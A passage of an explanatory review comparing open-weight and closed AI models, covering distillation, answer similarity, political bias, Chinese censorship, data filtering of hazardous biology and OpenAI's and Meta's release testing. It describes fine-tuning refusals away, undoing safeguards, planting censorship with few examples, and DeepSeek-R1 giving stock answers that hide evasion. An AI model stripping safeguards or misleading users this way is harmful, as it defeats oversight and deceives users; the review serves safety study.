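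The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard prompt, which gives the model's name and developer. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt for the test, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. For cats and eagles, turning off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The researchers also found subliminal learning in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

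These results don't show that all subliminal learning depends on LoRA. The original study also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Still, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain similarities between Claude and Kimi, which come from different developers and presumably started from different weights. It is a more plausible explanation when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on answers from another version of the same model.

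### What a resemblance can prove

Distillation makes similar answers weaker evidence that two models share an original corpus. The strength of such evidence depends on this ratio:

P(similar answers, given a shared corpus) / P(similar answers, given separate corpora)

Suppose the first probability is 0.8. If models with separate corpora rarely gave similar answers, with a probability of 0.2, the ratio would be 4 and the similarity would be moderately good evidence of a shared corpus. If distillation raised the second probability to 0.6, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the similarity would tell us very little. (These numbers are invented.)

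A student model's ability to repeat long passages from obscure books is still useful evidence about its training data. A teacher's answers to programming questions are very unlikely to include whole chapters of a forgotten novel, so a student that can repeat those chapters probably learned them from another source.

Distillation can also hide an effect of release policy. If a developer trains its open model on its closed model's answers, the two may behave alike even if they would have differed when trained separately. For instance, Muse Glimmer's similarity to Muse Spark doesn't show that Meta would have made the same choices for an open model built from scratch.

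A model introducing itself as Claude or ChatGPT is poor evidence of distillation, although some users cite it as proof that the model copied a rival. A model predicts its own name like any other text, and it may have learned the name from conversations that people posted online. A system prompt can also supply a false name. For some of their tests, Nief and colleagues gave Qwen a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT.

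Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, so someone who asked Moonshot's model, Kimi, for its name during that time might have received Claude's answer.

If someone runs a model's downloaded weights without a system prompt and it still gives another model's name, the cause can't be hidden instructions or a service forwarding requests to that other model. But the model could have learned the name from web pages rather than through distillation. A correct name doesn't show that the developer avoided distillation either, since the developer can easily replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training.

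## Opinions, censorship and similarity of answers

Chatbots from rival companies often give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. If open-weight models mostly resembled each other, or had different opinions from closed ones, release policy would be one possible cause. Researchers have measured this similarity in several ways, and each result should be compared with the similarity expected by chance.

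### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", based on ones people had sent to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 open and closed models and reported detailed results for 25, sampling 50 answers to each request from each model. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, and compared the embeddings. Answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

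Each model usually gave similar answers to the same request. The average similarity among its 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The 1,250 answers to the request about time formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

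Models with different release policies also gave similar answers. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had similarity scores of 0.82 with one of Alibaba's hosted Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But most of these pairs are answers to different requests, such as a metaphor about time and an advertisement for a phone case, which would have little in common whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues warn that this isn't a matched baseline. A fairer one would be how similar different people's answers to the same request are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

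Kim and colleagues themselves studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models got wrong and checked how often they chose the same wrong option. If models picked wrong options at random, the expected agreement on questions with *k* options would be:

chance agreement = 1 / (*k* − 1)

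With four options, three are wrong, so two models that both err would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues averaged this over all the questions in each of two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Chance agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

But random choice is a weak baseline, because some of the agreement comes from the questions and not from anything the models share. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, and students who don't know the answer tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key had a mistake, the best models would also seem to make the same error.

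Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On HELM, the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies was 60.2%. Agreement rose by 2.2 points if the models came from the same company, and by 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they came from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the developer mattered more. Sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

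The main regression doesn't include release status, so it can't show whether an open and a closed model agree less than two open models do. But the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are open, so the high agreement there can't depend on closed models.

### Forecasting errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so he could calculate each model's error:

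error = forecast probability − outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not)

The errors of the three models had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range he takes from earlier research. He concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

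However, the measure produces a high correlation almost automatically, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast by picking random numbers between 0 and 1, without consulting each other, and half the events happen. The correlation between their errors would be:

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

These two people share no information, yet their errors are about as correlated as those of the three models. The models forecast much better than random numbers would, which should reduce the automatic part of the correlation but wouldn't remove it. Without a baseline that accounts for that automatic part, the figures are weak evidence that the models share blind spots. All three models are closed, so the study can't show whether release policy makes a difference.

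### Why models converge

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models give similar answers. One is that every large developer trains on much of the same public web. Post-training could also make models trained on different text sound alike, if companies reward answers that human raters find helpful and raters everywhere like the same polite, tidy answers. Distillation could also make a student model resemble its teacher.

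Models' answers may also become more similar because the models are getting better at the same task. Accurate models may learn the same rules, which usually work, and make the same mistakes when those rules fail, while weaker models make more random mistakes. This would explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, although accurate models may also have more training data in common.

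If shared pretraining data is the main cause of the similarity between models' answers, base models should already give similar answers before post-training. If post-training is the main cause, the similarity should increase sharply after it. Kim and colleagues cite one study that points to post-training. In it, Wu and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers, but they measured variety within a single model. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues nor Spiro tested the explanations against each other.

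All of these causes can affect open and closed models alike, though publishing weights makes distillation easier.

### Political opinions

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of political answers to include both open and closed models. Barmettler gave 66 models, 26 open and 40 closed, the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. He compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament.

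All 66 models were in a small area left of the parliamentary average. Agreement was 92.3% among the leading models from 19 families, compared with 88.6% among politicians from the same party. Neither release status nor the developer's country predicted a model's position (p = 0.870 and 0.872). If neither factor had any effect, differences at least as large as those observed would still occur about 87% of the time.

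The study could have missed small differences, and Barmettler tested each factor separately instead of estimating them together. Models from one developer also aren't independent, but he got the same result when he treated each of the 27 model families as a single case.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, had reached a similar conclusion with 30 open and 13 closed models from 2023 and 2024. They used questions from American opinion surveys and asked each one ten times. Their score combines the direction of a model's answers with their consistency:

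score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are among Democratic, Republican and neutral. It is 0 if all the answers are the same and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) if they are evenly divided. A model that gave eight Democratic and two neutral answers would have a direction of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.72, so its score would be about 0.44.

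The average score was 0.23, slightly on the Democratic side, and release status had no significant effect on whether a model was centre-right, centre-left or left-leaning. Release status did predict whether models answered. Open models gave a valid answer 76% of the time and closed models 45%, in an analysis that also controlled for release date and region. Peng and colleagues suggest that commercial models have stricter guardrails. But they didn't control for the developer, and the 13 closed models came from only five companies, so much of the gap could be due to two or three cautious companies.

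One pair from the same developer did differ sharply. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the highest scores, 0.80, while its open-weight Gemma 2 27B had the lowest, −0.39. One pair isn't enough to show that release policy caused the difference, since the models also differed in size and probably in post-training. If Gemini refused many of the questions, its score may also depend on the few it answered. Still, a company's open and closed models don't always express the same opinions.

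Model size could explain part of such a gap. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models consistently gave more left-wing answers to statements about German politics, though the language of the questions had a bigger effect than size. But Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of size among the open models they tested.

### How the questions change the answers

Models may answer differently when they have to decide on a specific law than when they fill in a questionnaire about politics in the abstract. Barmettler tested this by giving leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asking them to vote yes or no. Eight models answered often enough to be analysed.

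These models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but with centre and centre-right parties in the referendums. On average, they were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, and 22 points closer to Die Mitte in the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted. Part of the change may come from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote, though Barmettler argues that this couldn't have reversed the order of the parties.

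Some of the apparent opinions came from a tendency to vote no. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. On a test of mostly progressive proposals, it would have looked conservative.

The models also varied widely in how consistent they were across Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 98% of the votes, Claude on 94%, Llama on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Closed models tended to be more consistent, but the open-weight DeepSeek reached 81%, close to the 83% of the closed Grok and Qwen models. With so few models, the pattern could simply reflect how much effort each developer put into these languages.

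Other researchers disagree about how serious this instability is. Barmettler cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which rewording a popular political test changed the results so much that they compared the test to a "spinning arrow". He also cites a later study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and the wording less than 2%. Both findings can be true, because a model's exact position may be unreliable even if the ranking of models on one questionnaire is fairly stable.

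Barmettler's finding that the developer's country made no difference also applies only to the kind of question he asked. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to train its model to take a particular view of the Swiss minimum wage, but it has strong reasons to control what the model tells users about the Chinese government.

### Censorship in the weights

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents and Taiwan. They asked each model each question many times, usually in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models between 0% and 2.8%.

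Pan and Xu didn't analyse release policy, but their results allow a rough comparison:

| Developer's country | Open-weight model | Refusals | Closed model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek (2025) | About 36% | Ernie Bot (2023) | About 32% |
| United States | Llama 2, "uncensored" version (2023) | 2.8% | GPT-4o (2025) | 0% |

Refusal rates differ by a few percentage points between the open and closed models in each country, but by more than 30 points between the two countries. If publishing weights caused the refusals, Llama should have refused much more often and Ernie Bot much less, although this comparison covers only four models from different years.

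Counting refusals also misses some censorship, because a model can give an inaccurate answer instead of refusing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, so their results don't show whether the censorship was in the weights or came from the host. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, focused on the version of DeepSeek-R1 that people can run themselves, and reported that the censorship was in the model. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To exclude questions that most models would refuse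 for safety reasons, they removed any that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept the roughly 10,000 that R1 censored.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions it skipped the reasoning. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer praising China or repeating the government's position, and in the other 2.7% it openly refused. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Someone who didn't know the subject might not realise that the model was avoiding the question.

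Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 censored, so their collection can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The share of the original questions that R1 censored also depended on the language they were translated into. It was 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

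*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less obvious form of censorship in R1, in which the model produces information in its reasoning and then leaves it out of its answer. On the 99 most heavily censored topics in the paper's data, R1's written reasoning usually contained many more of the sensitive terms than its final answer.

### Where the censorship enters training

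R1's censorship could have come from its pretraining text or from post-training. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the questions that R1 did. Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored, but the difference is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek added much of the censorship in R1's post-training.

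DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1 and released them. These models censored at most 0.3% of the questions. Fine-tuning on a model's outputs can therefore pass on much of its reasoning without its censorship, probably because few of the examples dealt with Chinese politics.

However, a developer could easily add political censorship to a model on purpose, with very little data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored other Chinese topics that weren't in the added examples. Its scores in mathematics and science changed little, so tests of general ability would probably not reveal the censorship.

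### Censorship by the host

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the official DeepSeek app also censors answers through filters on DeepSeek's servers. These filters monitor questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer avoids the filters but still gets the censorship in the weights.

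Other Chinese services also appear to filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that Alibaba's closed Qwen3 Max returned error codes on some sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then deleted the conversation.

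Error codes and deleted conversations are clear signs of a filter, but a refusal could come from either the model's weights or the host. Outsiders can tell which only if they can run the weights without the host's software. The release policy therefore affects how precisely researchers can describe the censorship, even when users of the official apps would notice no difference.

### Law and state media

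Chinese law is a likely reason for much of this censorship. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu explain that companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and must prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

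A company can meet China's censorship requirements by adding a filter to its service, training the model to comply, or doing both. If it relies on a filter and then publishes the weights, people who download the model get a less censored version than people who use the service. If it trains the censorship into the model and publishes the weights, the censorship also affects users whom Chinese law doesn't cover.

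Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the law is the cause. Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from Chinese text that was already censored. But the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions to the same model, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested in a version from before the rules took effect, also had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models. It came out of an academic project, though, which might explain the difference just as well.

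State control of the media also affects models that no Chinese regulator oversees. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public web corpus for training models, for text that closely matched articles the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

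Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the text can shift the answers of a small model with little Chinese in its original training data, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a leading model.

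The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in two languages. Commercial models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in a news report for Fortune, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the government had more control over the media, models portrayed it more favourably in the country's own language. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment with Llama. The pattern appears in American companies' closed models even though no foreign government ordered it.

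### Retraining a censored model

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies remove censorship that the developer built into it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with DeepSeek-R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used them to train the model further. It published the result as R1-1776.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers. They compared its answers with full answers they had managed to get from the original R1, using GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 to judge accuracy. GPT-4.1 chose R1-1776's answer only 41.8% of the time, and o3 chose it 37.5% of the time. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

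This suggests that retraining can remove a model's refusals without making its answers reliable. The evidence is limited, because both judges are language models from the same company and, as Kim and colleagues found, models often make the same mistakes. Perplexity could also have introduced its own slant when it chose the topics and answers. Even so, users of R1 can compare two versions and choose between them, whereas only Alibaba can retrain Qwen3 Max or turn off its filters.

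## Filtering hazardous material and deciding whether to publish weights

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A company that hosts the model can add safeguards beyond refusals, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and use the knowledge still in the model. If the model never learned how to grow a particular pathogen, that person has to find the information and train the model on it. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has more reason to filter its pretraining data.

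Researchers have had little success making safeguards harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo the existing methods. A possible explanation, from earlier research quoted in the paper, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, so a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden abilities back.

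### How a data filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to filter it with software. To remove text about biology that could be relevant to making weapons, O'Brien and colleagues ran a fast keyword screen on every document and a slower classifier on the documents that the screen flagged.

The screen flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms for the list from 15,231 scientific papers on relevant subjects, and terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers were then removed.

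The classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads a flagged document in sections and scores each one from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. If any section scores above a chosen threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

Two measures describe how well a filter works, where a "target" is a document that the developer wants to remove:

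recall = targets removed / all targets

precision = targets removed / all documents removed

On a labelled test collection, the keyword screen alone had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%, so it missed very little, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The harmless share was probably even higher in the real corpus, where few documents are about dangerous biology. The screen flagged 8.42% of that corpus, or about 35 million documents. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only 0.94% of the corpus, so it rated about 89% of the flagged documents as probably harmless. The keywords include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which suggests that a strict filter also deprives the model of some useful medical knowledge.

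Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more targets but loses more useful documents. If *M* is the harm from missing a target and *L* is the harm from losing a harmless document, a developer should remove a document when its probability of being a target is above:

threshold = *L* / (*L* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for their main models, which would make sense if missing a target were about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless document. They don't describe weighing the two mistakes this way, though, and the classifier's scores may not be accurate probabilities. Publishing the weights makes *M* larger, because no host can catch what the filter missed. A developer that plans to publish therefore has a reason to set a lower threshold and accept a corpus with less biology in it.

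After removing documents, a developer has to replace them, repeat some of the remaining text or train on less. In one version of the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the screen had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

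### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in how the researchers filtered their data. This isolates the effect of filtering much better than comparing commercial models.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Guessing at random would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a completion version, in which the model doesn't see the options together and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on this version too.

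| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in last stage | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

On the completion test, filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology.

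General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering with keywords alone lowered it by half a point, and the other filters raised it slightly. The results suggest that a developer can remove this material without making the model noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. The rise isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model, because most of it came from a single reading test.

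### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled the post-training protections.

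This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could do more. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running one for longer would cost little. They argue that good training data may be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, since it includes writing the test questions. The papers in the datasets also came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

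Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A person with a search tool or a folder of papers could therefore get around the filter, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that this person could also read the papers without the model.

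Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models much worse at using the summaries. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the answer in the prompt.

A filtered model can still use restricted papers that are supplied to it, so a host could offer the model to everyone and give it access to a library of those papers only when a trusted user is asking. A developer that publishes the weights can't control access in this way, because users can supply the papers themselves.

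O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors and added the altered versions to the training data. This was no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject.

These models are all small and weak by current standards, and the researchers tested them on factual questions, not on whether they could guide someone through laboratory work. The results therefore show that filtering can work, but not how much protection it would provide in a leading model.

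### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works less well on behaviour, such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, which needs no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick, even after safety training. The researchers who ran those studies suggested that a model may need to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

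Cybersecurity material is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. An article about how hackers exploit a coding mistake also helps programmers avoid it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats whether filtering can limit such closely connected skills as an open question.

Much of what a model needs for hacking is general skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) found that most of the failures of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Even if a developer deleted every hacking tutorial from the training data, the model would probably still get better at hacking as its programming and planning improved.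 Deleting enough code to prevent that would make it a poor coding assistant.

The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues raises further doubts about filtering at a larger scale. Bigger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that passed the filter. The developer may not discover the failure until the end of an expensive training run, when fixing it could mean starting again.

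### Whether filtering follows release policy

If planning to publish weights makes developers filter more, their open-weight models should have less dangerous material in their training data than their closed ones. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for these open-weight models by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. This suggests the developer's usual practice matters more than its release policy.

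But Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, report that the company also cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss to about half their size, which it hadn't done for its closed o4-mini model. They don't say that OpenAI did this because it planned to publish the weights, though that would be a natural reason.

Halving the data had little visible effect. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing and compared their answers on biology. The models had similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have done worse if the cut had removed much knowledge, but the two performed about equally well.

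That is a weak test of filtering, although it looks like a failure and Casper and colleagues describe it as one. OpenAI made some material rarer instead of removing it, so a fact that appeared in forty papers would probably still appear in about twenty. The comparison also can't show what the filters from GPT-4o achieved, because there was no version of gpt-oss without them.

Anthropic, whose models are closed, has also researched filtering training data. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others at the company, along with "Deep Ignorance", as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Anthropic had a reason to do this work even without plans to publish weights, because users sometimes get past a host's safeguards and thieves could steal the weights.

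O'Brien and colleagues list companies that, by August 2025, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data. They cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google and Meta were publishing the weights of Gemma and Llama at the time. None of these companies explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the results. The list includes no Chinese developer, although several were publishing leading open-weight models. It isn't a complete survey, and a developer may filter without mentioning it. This limited evidence suggests that filtering depends more on the developer than on its release policy.

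### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI needed to know what other people could modify it to do. The model's refusals were a poor guide because users could remove them. Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who had technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but lacked the resources to train such a model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without much loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory instructions that another OpenAI model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

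The training greatly improved the model's scores in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, its score rose from roughly zero to above the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but chance could explain the gain. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attacks unless the researchers gave it hints.

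One of the two criteria OpenAI used to judge the results was whether the altered model reached the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already placed its closed o3 model below that level, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests. The two did about equally well on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit.

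The company also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the altered version beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered version was below the High capability threshold. The company published the weights in August 2025.

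Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from open models, because they gave the extra training only to gpt-oss and not to the open models they compared it with. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because their training sets were small and they didn't try pretraining it further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

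They also acknowledge a problem with judging each release against existing models. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only a little risk, while the releases together gradually made dangerous abilities available to everyone. Avoiding this requires a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

### Meta's decisions about Muse

Meta reached a different result with Muse Spark in April 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemistry and biology before safeguards, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out an attack. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. It then approved the model for its own chatbot, Meta AI.

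Publishing the weights would have kept the refusals but removed the monitoring. This gave Meta a good safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed, although Meta's assessment covered launching the chatbot, not publishing the weights. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model distilled from Muse Spark. A smaller model usually retains less specialist knowledge, so it can be safer to publish even when it is distilled from a larger one.

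Meta also promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, confirms that the published model is based on version 1.2. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, so people can use it without an outside host.

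The April rating makes this decision harder to explain, since a later version of Muse Spark would probably contain at least as much biological knowledge as the first. Meta says the open version passed its release criteria, but Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) doesn't report whether Meta tested a version it had fine-tuned to be dangerous, as OpenAI did. If Meta tested only the published version, passing would be weak evidence about how dangerous other people could make it by fine-tuning. The criteria may also have changed, since Meta took them from a safety framework with a different name from the one it used in April.

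Other companies' releases may also have affected the decision. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in carrying out an attack. One open model scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and lower on chemical threats, 53.3 to 66.7. The two tied at 92.0 on practical execution. On some of these tests, then, a model that anyone could already download did at least as well as Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta considered high risk.

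### Few developers publish this kind of testing

OpenAI's worst-case study was unusual. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of the gpt-oss release without presenting comparable tests. They point out that developers have no shared standard for deciding what is safe to publish, and they criticise OpenAI for relying on its own framework without outside oversight. OpenAI got feedback from outside groups, including SecureBio and the testing organisation METR, but it made the decision to publish itself.

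The problem has continued in more recent releases. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four practices they checked, and most followed none. They also proposed ways of testing that account for the particular risks of open weights.

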